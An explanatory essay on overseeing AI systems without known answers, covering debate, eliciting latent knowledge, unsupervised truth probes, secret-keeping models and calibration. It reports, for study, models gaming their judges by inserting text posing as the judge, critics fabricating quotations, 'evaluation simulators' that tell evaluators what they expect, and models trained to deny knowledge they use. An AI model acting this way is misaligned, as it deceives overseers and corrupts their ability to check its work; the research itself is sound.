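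Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, while the rewards kept rising. The model had learned to insert text posing as the judge or the critic, and late in training nearly every solution contained it. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. Its greater benefit was preventing the later decline, because people without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

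This is good evidence that debate can help a judge that lacks ability, but the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every time, and Kenton and colleagues had to limit its critiques to 150 words. They think critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. When they weakened the judge further, the critic made up quotations and the judge often believed them.

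They also tried rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model readily learned to classify solutions as right or wrong. A system may recognize the truth without being able to persuade a weaker judge of it. It is also unclear whether debate helps outside mathematics, on questions where a persuasive mistake is harder to expose.

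### When the debaters and the judge make the same mistakes

Like voters or proof checkers, a critic and a judge catch more errors together than either does alone only if they miss different ones. If the critic shares the proposer's misconception, it won't object, however capable the judge is.

Models tend to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. They agreed more often if both were accurate overall, came from the same developer or had the same architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also found that more capable models made more similar errors, even after allowing for the agreement that high accuracy produces by chance. Question difficulty explained little of this similarity, and switching to a different architecture might not prevent it.

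In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the proposer and critic were the same network and the judge belonged to the same model family. Debate still helped, so the three can't have shared all their mistakes. But the researchers could measure the remaining errors only because they had the correct answers. Without those, people can't distinguish an error shared by all three from a correct answer.

More varied judges may help. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, and that this pattern reversed in diverse panels. Adding people brings in some variety, but language models learned from human writing, so the debaters may have learned the same misconceptions that are common among people.

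## Can a system's knowledge be read out when nobody has the answers?

A debate reveals only what the systems say, but a system's activations may contain information that never appears in its answers. If people could read that information, they would depend less on the skill of a judge. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a system to tell people what it knows even when nobody can check what it says.

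### A diamond and a camera

Their main example, which *core assumptions of elk* reproduces, is an AI system that controls a vault built to protect a diamond. One part of the system predicts what the vault's sensors will show after a sequence of actions, and a planning program searches for sequences after which everything looks fine. One such sequence might let a thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The camera would then show the same picture as if the diamond were safe. But to predict that picture, the system may have had to work out that someone would tamper with the camera. As *some hacky elk ideas* explains, the predictor, unlike people, knows which earlier signs to look for.

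To read out this knowledge, people could train a reporter, a program that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They would watch videos of cases they understand, write down the right answers, and train the reporter to give them. Two very different kinds of reporter would give the right answers in training. A direct translator reports what the predictor knows, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer.

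| What happens | What the video shows | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

Collecting more examples of the first two kinds doesn't help, because the two reporters agree whenever the person's conclusion is right and the predictor knows the answer. Examples of the third kind make things worse because people label them "yes", which rewards the human simulator and penalizes the direct translator.

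### An impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into a theorem. They represent the world as a set of variables linked by cause and effect. Developers can observe some of the variables, and the rest are latent for them. The reward in training can depend only on what the developers observe. A question asks for the value of some variable $Y$, and the system's answer $y$ is honest if it is the system's own best guess:

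$$P_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge P_A(Y = \hat y \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat y$$

Here $o$ is what the system observes and $P_A$ is the probability according to its own model of the world. An honest answer can be wrong, as when a football referee repeats a linesman's mistaken call. But Friedl and colleagues show that, in a broad class of environments, a capable enough system with enough information is honest exactly when its answers are true. So rewarding true answers seems like a good way to train honesty.

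The trouble is that an evaluator rewards the system for matching the evaluator's own best guess. Suppose fake pictures fool the evaluator in 2 percent of the training cases, and the system can tell which cases these are. An honest system gets 98 percent of the possible reward, while one that always gives the evaluator's answer gets all of it. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of system an evaluation simulator. They prove that if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes in training, every system that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest in this way.

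Their main theorem applies when an evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in at least one other situation. In that case, a training strategy that does not favor any one of the systems that perform optimally in training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

The proof compares a system that tries to give the most probable answer with one that tries to match the evaluator. In training, the evaluator is always right, so the same behavior is best for both goals. A system that always tries to match the evaluator therefore performs perfectly in training, but it gives the wrong answer when the evaluator is wrong.

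The proof is short and relies mostly on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues count a strategy as indifferent between two systems if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either one. The theorem therefore limits what developers can be certain of, but it doesn't show that an evaluation simulator is likely.

It also leaves several ways around the problem. Real training methods favor some solutions over others, and they may favor honesty. In the weak-to-strong experiments, students often did better than their teachers, even though copying the teachers' labels would have scored best in training. A human simulator has to model people's mistakes as well as the facts, which could make it harder to learn. But a language model has already had to model those mistakes to predict what people write. I don't think anyone can say in general whether this bias favors honesty.

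Developers could also reward something other than the answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback on interpretations of a model's activations. Their theorem is about behavior and does not cover this kind of feedback. Developers could also accept a high chance of honesty instead of a guarantee.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. But nobody can supply labels from an ideal evaluator, so developers would still have to hope that the model extends the pattern correctly.

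### Looking for truth in the activations

A probe can find a property in a model's activations if researchers have labeled examples of it. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find truth without labels. They reasoned that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and that few other properties in a model behave this way.

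Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It records the model's activations for each and subtracts the average for all the "Yes" texts or all the "No" texts, so that the ending itself is less conspicuous. It then trains a probe to turn the activations into two probabilities, $p^+$ that the "Yes" text is true and $p^-$ that the "No" text is. The probe minimizes the average of

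$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero if the probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe for avoiding a choice by giving both texts a probability of one half. For example:

$$\begin{aligned} p^+ = 0.9,\; p^- = 0.2: \quad & L = (0.9 - 0.8)^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.05 \\ p^+ = 0.5,\; p^- = 0.5: \quad & L = (0.5 - 0.5)^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.25 \end{aligned}$$

Swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the loss, so CCS sorts answers into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true. To measure accuracy, the researchers chose whichever assignment scored better, which requires knowing the answers. They also describe a way that could in principle identify the true group without labels.

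Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time. Asking the models directly, and correcting for their bias toward particular answers, gave 67.2 percent. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7 percent, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

The most suggestive result came from putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but CCS on the same model stayed above 82 percent. The extra text may simply have confused the model, since Burns and colleagues note that it behaved much the same when the earlier answers were correct. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model still knew the truth while imitating the errors.

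Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not distinguish truth from other properties that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the letter "k". A probe for any such property can output $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities then always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero, the same as for a probe that detects truth.

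This shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. CCS uses a simple probe, which can't pick out every property, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what it finds in practice. They randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of texts about whether a movie review was positive. CCS then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews, and many of its probes sorted the texts perfectly by the added word. When the texts instead included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes predicted her opinion.

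In another experiment, the texts only explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then gave the same wrong answers about companies as Alice, but still classified texts on other topics well.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that stricter tests of consistency would solve the problem. A language model predicts text better if it can represent what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. The human simulator's answers could be one of these sets of beliefs. Burns had suggested there would be few such sets, so people could go through them and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues expect many. But even two would be a problem if they differed only on questions nobody can answer.

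### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a model's predictions instead of its activations. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), starts with unlabeled examples, such as a set of answers to mathematics problems, and looks for labels that the model can easily predict from one another. A set of labeled examples $D$ gets the score

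$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) - I(D)$$

where $y_i$ is the label on example $x_i$, and $D_{-i}$ is all the other labeled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets how much the two parts matter.

Suppose there are four answers, and we label the correct ones "true" and the others "false". If the model recognizes this pattern, it might give each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, and the logarithms of these probabilities sum to −0.42. If we label the answers at random and the model can only guess, it gives each label a probability of 0.5, and the sum is −2.77. The labels would also be easy to predict if they were all "true", but then two different answers to the same problem would both be labeled "true", which counts as a contradiction.

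The search typically starts with about eight random labels. It then labels or relabels one example at a time, fixes any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score goes up. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, so it doesn't get stuck. Developers can then train the model on the labels it finds.

This method worked as well as training on the correct labels for school mathematics and for questions that exploit common misconceptions. It did better than training on crowdworkers' labels at judging which of two chatbot responses was more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues were so suspicious of these results that they removed the labels from their files and ran the method again. One of them also replicated the results separately.

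They also had models guess which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached 80 percent accuracy, the same as with correct labels, while human judges managed only about 60 percent. As with race in X-rays, the answers existed but people couldn't work them out from the same data. The researchers then used ICM in training a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as a version trained with Anthropic's usual human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

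*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation. Methods like ICM choose, from many possible sets of labels, one that is likely as a whole under the pretrained model. This works well if the model has already learned from pretraining which patterns are common in the world.

ICM fails if nothing leads the model to the right pattern. Wen and colleagues showed this by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. Truth is a much more natural pattern than a preference for poems that mention the sun, but so is "what an educated person would say". The questions about misconceptions are some evidence that ICM can pick out truth over popular belief. However, people have written corrections of those misconceptions, so an educated person's answers would probably have scored well too.

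### Three harder tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test datasets are too convenient. They tested several methods, including CCS and a method similar to ICM that needs less computation, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. Another was a probe trained on easy questions with known answers (which of two numbers is larger), in the hope that it would also work on hard questions.

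A method may pick up something in the data that is more prominent than truth. The researchers gave models pairs of solutions to mathematics problems and asked which was better. When they added that a professor favored one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Unusual punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. Except for some combinations of many probes, every method gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

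*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed a fix that groups similar activations and adjusts each group separately before looking for truth. Canavan and colleagues found that it did not help much with the professor's opinions.

They also varied the balance of true and false examples, because people looking for rare problems will mostly have examples without them. In one test, the methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. When at least 99 percent of the training examples were safe, only the probe trained on easy questions had an AUC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

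The remaining challenge was to recognize questions that have no right answer. The researchers mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics solutions and middling scores to the value judgments. The researchers measured how much of the spread in scores came from the mathematics. This share would be 50 percent if a method scored both kinds alike and close to 100 percent if it gave extreme scores only to the mathematics. All the methods that had no correct labels stayed below 60 percent, even though some were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

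Combining methods sometimes helped, but not reliably. The models were fairly small, and mixing mathematics with politics is artificial, so larger models or improved methods may do better. But if a probe has learned the professor's opinion instead of the truth, people without the answers won't notice. Even in these experiments, the researchers used correct answers to decide which end of each label-free probe meant "true".

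### Facts that models don't state

All these methods assume that models hold information they don't express. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tried to measure how much. For each question they collected right and wrong answers and scored them all. They defined knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

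They then compared external and internal scores. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely it is to produce an answer, or to say "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe trained on the model's activations for about 2,000 other questions with known answers. If the external $K$ were 0.5 and the internal $K$ 0.7, the model would have 40 percent more knowledge by the internal measure.

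That was the average difference across three models, on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, the authors of books, the makers of products and musicians' record labels. It ranged from 14 percent for a Llama model to 57 percent for a Gemma model. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Running a model many times and picking the best answer therefore can't help with these questions.

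This is good evidence that activations carry facts that the outputs don't reveal, but it may overstate the difference. The probe was trained on correct answers, while the external scores were not, and Gekhman and colleagues tried only three external scores, although their definition requires the internal score to beat every possible one. The probe also examined answers that had already been given to the model. People often recognize a name they could not have recalled, and we wouldn't say they had been hiding it. Finally, latent knowledge requires that the model use the information, and the probe doesn't show that it does.

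### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted the knowledge themselves, so they knew the models used it. They trained three families of models to act on a piece of information but deny having it. For example, one model wrote replies that fit a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers then tried to expose the secrets with various methods, some of which required access to the models' activations. A method succeeded if it helped another language model, acting as an auditor, guess the secret.

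The best methods in all three settings were prefill attacks, which don't need the model's activations. In a prefill attack, the researchers write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "The user's gender is", and let the model continue. A model that has learned to deny knowing something may still complete a sentence about it.

This success may not carry over to knowledge that no human has. A planted secret is a fact that people can easily put into words, and the model has read many sentences like the one it has to complete. If a model had worked out something about chemistry that nobody had described, it might complete a sentence about it with what a chemist would write, which is the same answer a human simulator would give.

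The knowledge also stays hidden for different reasons in the two cases. The secret-keeping models had learned to deny something they could otherwise say, so getting around the denial was enough to reveal it. In the vault, the reporter may never have learned to translate the predictor's activations, so there would be no denial to get around.

Some of a system's internal representations may have no corresponding human concept. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, and acknowledge that this may not hold for advanced systems. The researchers who extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero started with unnamed lists of numbers, so they had to teach the concepts to grandmasters through examples.

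Cywiński and colleagues could also score every guess because they had planted the secrets. But if a method reports that a camera will be tampered with, people can't tell whether it has found real knowledge or made a mistake. Running the method on models without secrets would show how often it raises false alarms, but only for the kinds of secrets people know how to plant.

A closer test would use facts that the reporter's trainers can't see but that somebody else can check. The vault could have a scale under the diamond, with its readings left out of training. People could then fake the camera's picture, train the reporter on labels from the video, and compare its answers with the scale. According to *some hacky elk ideas*, holding back a sensor works best when faking its readings takes different work from faking those of the other sensors. A reporter that passed would have told the truth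 where a person watching the video would have been wrong. It might still be simulating a person who can see both the video and the scale, and it would then fail when a thief faked both.

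## Does a system know when it is right?

People who can't check a system's answers could still use some of them if its confidence showed which ones were right. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that turn out right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p$$

When a calibrated system gives answers with 70 percent confidence, about 70 percent of them are right. A single answer can't show whether a system is calibrated. Claude's 0.05 percent forecast for proving the Riemann hypothesis looks bad in hindsight, but about one in 2,000 of a calibrated forecaster's 0.05 percent forecasts should come true.

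Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Another forecaster announces 99 percent before every wet day and 95 percent before every dry one. Her numbers are far too high on average, but anyone who notices the pattern will know when to take an umbrella.

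### One hundred conjectures

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties on open research problems. In August 2026, the researchers had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes. They asked it to choose conjectures it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling and to estimate its chance for each. Copies of the model then worked on the problems for about three weeks.

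The researchers excluded 13 problems. Eight were already solved when the model gave its estimates, and five had faulty wording, which in two cases let the model give an answer that missed the point of the original question. The model settled nine of the other 87. All nine have Lean certificates, though some assume geometric facts that Lean's library can't yet express.

The model's mean estimate was 0.617, so if it had been calibrated it would have settled about 54 problems. Khaitan and colleagues grouped the problems by estimate:

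| Estimate | Problems | Mean estimate | Expected to be solved | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 22.1 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 11.8 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 12.3 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 6.6 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.9 | 0 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the mean estimate and the success rate, with each band weighted by its number of problems:

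$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of problems in band $b$, $N$ is the total, and $\bar p_b$ and $\bar y_b$ are the band's mean estimate and success rate. The first band contributes $\frac{42}{87} \times (0.525 - 0.048) = 0.2303$, and the five together give

$$0.2303 + 0.1240 + 0.1071 + 0.0414 + 0.0103 = 0.513$$

A calibrated system would have an expected calibration error (ECE) near zero. But the ECE depends on where the confidence bands begin and end, and a band with only one problem gives little evidence of calibration.

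The Brier score needs no bands. It is the average squared difference between the estimate $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a solved problem and 0 for an unsolved one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The model gave an estimate of 0.85 for a geometry problem that it solved, which adds $0.15^2 = 0.0225$ to the sum of squared errors. It gave the same estimate for a conjecture that it only reduced to two unproved conditions, which adds $0.85^2 = 0.7225$. Its Brier score was 0.351 (lower is better), which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by estimating 0.5 for every problem. Estimating 0.103, the actual success rate, for every problem would have scored about 0.093.

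However, neither constant estimate would have shown which problems to work on. AUROC, the same area under the curve that researchers used for the X-ray models, measures how well estimates do this. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one, with ties counting half. With nine problems solved and 78 unsolved, the model's AUROC was 0.714, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Its average estimate was 0.70 for the problems it solved and 0.61 for the others.

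Dividing every estimate by six would leave the AUROC at 0.714, because the order of the problems would stay the same. But it would cut the ECE to about 0.065 if the problems stayed in the same five groups. The model's ranking was therefore informative, even though its probabilities were much too high. A mathematician could have used the ranking, since the model solved 24 percent of the 17 problems with estimates of at least 0.75, compared with 7 percent of the rest. But she could not have known to divide by six until she had seen how many problems the model solved.

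The study has serious limits. The model chose the problems itself and kept only those with high estimates. If its guesses about conjectures in general are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, this would tend to select overestimates. There was also no fixed budget, so the model could have produced some of the ranking just by working harder on problems it considered promising.

Khaitan and colleagues tested only one model, and five of its nine successes came from two groups of closely related problems. When they allowed for such groups in an analysis of all 92 problems open at the time of the estimates, the 95 percent interval for the AUROC was 0.41 to 0.91. Chance could explain the ranking, but not the gap between 62 percent and 10 percent, which is much too large.

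### How training changes confidence

Earlier language models did better on easier questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that larger models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, but less so when one of the options was "none of the above".

Pretraining helps to explain this. Suppose that, as far as a model can tell, the answer to a certain kind of question is A 70 percent of the time and B otherwise. If the model gives A the probability $q$, its expected score in pretraining is

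$$0.7 \log q + 0.3 \log (1-q)$$

which is highest when $q = 0.7$. Pretraining therefore rewards a probability that matches the facts. Now suppose that developers train the model further, with 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Its expected score becomes $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, which keeps rising until $q = 1$. The model earns most by always answering A, and its output probabilities no longer show that it should be unsure.

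Training on human preferences can have a similar effect. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the models of 2022 looked miscalibrated after training on human feedback until researchers adjusted a single temperature setting. Raising the temperature makes all of a model's probabilities less extreme. If that restores calibration, the training mostly exaggerated the model's confidence and left the underlying information in place.

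Moon also measured the change in four families of small open models whose developers have released versions from several stages of training. On multiple-choice questions, models gave their chosen option a higher probability than their accuracy justified, and the gap was about 9 percentage points larger after preference training than before. The comparison is observational, and Moon notes that the four families are related. Moon also cites recent studies in which later training sometimes made confidence more useful and sometimes less, so the effect of preference training varies.

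### Predicting success at a task

An agent that takes many steps needs to estimate whether it will succeed before it has an answer to judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. More capable models did not usually make better estimates, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

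The researchers then tested whether models become more cautious after failing. They offered each model nine contracts in sequence, each paying \$1 for a correct program and costing \$1 for an incorrect one. The model could decline any contract. It could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The researchers showed the model its earlier results and warned it that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence.

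Only some models learned from this. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and kept earning about nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. But its estimates of its chances of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, and it got no better at telling which tasks it could do. Every model's estimates still averaged above 50 percent after it had failed half the time.

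A model can make more money by becoming more cautious, without learning anything new about its abilities. Suppose it estimates a 90 percent chance of success on tasks it can usually do and 75 percent on tasks it usually can't. If it accepts every contract with an estimate above 50 percent, it accepts them all. If a few failures lead it to raise that threshold to 80 percent, it accepts only the tasks it can usually do and starts to make money, though its ranking of the tasks hasn't changed. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates and some aversion to risk, so most of the poor decisions came from inaccurate estimates.

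The contracts didn't test whether a model knew its own particular strengths. The researchers used only tasks that either every model in the original group could solve or none could, so a model could do well just by judging which tasks are hard for language models in general.

In the last experiment, ten models repaired real software, and each gave a new estimate of its chance of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they later solved, which at first improved their ranking of the tasks. But they also slowly gained confidence on tasks they later failed, and their ranking ended up worse than at the start. For several of them, it recovered when the researchers asked them to reflect on the finished work. Models trained to reason at length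 did no better than the others.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, found the same overconfidence in newer models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with public weights, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 and 38. On a harder set of tasks, all three models' estimates fell, but by less than their success rates did.

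The small models were also worse at recognizing success afterwards. Suvarna and colleagues had one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, attempt each task 32 times, then asked each model to pick the best attempt. Random picks would be successful 42 percent of the time, and a perfect judge's picks 85 percent. Qwen3.5-9B picked a successful attempt 54 percent of the time, and GLM-5.2 did so 65 percent of the time. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded only once but judged 31 of its 32 attempts successful.

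People might not do much better. Barkan and colleagues cite a study in which models were about as good as people, or better, at predicting which questions they would get right. But that study used trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures, and nobody has collected human estimates for these long coding tasks.

### Why guessing pays

A model often produces a plausible falsehood, known as a hallucination, instead of admitting that it doesn't know something. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace this to both pretraining and the way people grade models.

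For pretraining, they relate producing statements to recognizing valid ones. Anyone can turn a language model into a recognizer by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Suppose we test this recognizer on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \ge 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{rec}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

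where $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own statements that are errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{rec}}$ is the share of test statements that the recognizer gets wrong. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid statements and errors. The term $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration in the probabilities the model gives to texts, which pretraining tends to keep small.

If a person appears nowhere in the training data, the recognizer can only guess whether a given birthday is right, so $\text{err}_{\text{rec}}$ is about one half. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. Unless the model is badly miscalibrated, its error rate on such birthdays must then be close to 100 percent.

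We can estimate how many facts a model has never seen by counting the ones it has seen only once. A butterfly collector who has caught many species only once has probably missed many others. Likewise, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already derived a similar bound. The "must" applies only to models that predict text well. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when it is unsure.

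Later training could teach models to abstain, but developers often judge the result with tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, a guess with even a 1 percent chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined used this scoring.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that accuracy scores can favor the less reliable model. On a set of obscure factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

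Their remedy is to tell the model in advance what an error costs. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a chosen threshold. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The 2025 paper gives 2 here, which doesn't fit its own formula, and the 2026 version gives 3.) A model that is 80 percent likely to be right can expect $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points and should answer. At 70 percent it can expect $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$ and should abstain.

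In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models from different companies. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered.

The account leaves open how much the reward for guessing matters. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 paper names both a lack of ability and a reward for guessing as causes of hallucination, but doesn't separate them empirically. Vempala, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

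A reward for guessing explains why a model answers when it is unsure, but not why it overestimates its chances. A student who guesses on an exam can know that she is guessing. Barkan and colleagues told models repairing software that they were being graded on the accuracy of their estimates, not on their success, but nearly all of them stayed highly overconfident. The reward could still be the cause, since one instruction may not undo habits formed over a whole course of training.

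Moon gave small models a possible answer, the probability that it was right and the scoring rule, so they only had to decide whether to give the answer. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.037. A lack of self-knowledge can't explain this, because Moon had supplied the probability. In another test, a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised their abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. Changing the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 then made almost no difference.

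This doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues' proposal to change the tests that developers use to improve their models. But training for stated thresholds has had mixed results. A small model that Moon trained this way did not respond consistently to thresholds it hadn't seen in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that also failed and presents a new method designed to succeed.

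### Other ways to obtain confidence

Any chatbot can readily state its confidence as a number, but that number may have little to do with how the system acts. In Barkan and colleagues' contracts, the models' stated estimates predicted their decisions well. But Moon's small models were only about 6 percentage points more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below.

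People with access to a model's output probabilities can use those instead. The probability of a whole sentence is a poor guide to whether the answer is right, because a model divides its probability among many ways of wording the same answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* describes a method that avoids this problem, in which researchers show the model one of its own answers, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability of "true". Moon asks the question twice with the options in opposite orders, in case the model favors one of the letters labeling the options. These probabilities still need adjusting before anyone can treat them as the chance that an answer is right.

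Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong, so this check would have caught the error. But when they asked the same model ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3, although there is only one, so two wrong answers could easily agree. As with a vote among experts, this check catches only errors that vary between attempts.

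In their 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the researchers stated the penalties in the question, the method improved every model's score.

A probe can also predict whether a model's answer will be right, and it may find information missing from the output, as Gekhman and colleagues' probe did. But researchers usually train probes on questions with known answers.

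### Confidence on questions nobody can check

Known answers are also necessary for choosing a temperature or finding out that a model's estimates are six times too high. People who use them to correct a system's confidence assume that the confidence will be off by the same amount on new questions. Moon tested this assumption on two sets of trivia questions, using a rule that answered only when a model's adjusted probability exceeded a threshold. The rule did well at a threshold of 0.5 when Moon made the adjustment with answers from the same questions. When Moon made the adjustment on one set and applied it to the other, the rule did worse at 0.75 than giving the models the option to write "I abstain". Both sets contain short factual questions with known answers, and uncheckable questions may differ from these far more than the two sets differ from each other.

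Adjusting a system's confidence to fit the answers people can check can make it less accurate for the answers they can't. Suppose a system is 80 percent confident in all its answers, and is right about 95 percent of arithmetic questions and 65 percent of legal ones. On a test with equal numbers of both, it is perfectly calibrated. If people can check only the arithmetic, they will find it underconfident and raise its confidence in all its answers to 95 percent. They will then trust its legal answers much more than they should, and they won't be able to detect the mistake.

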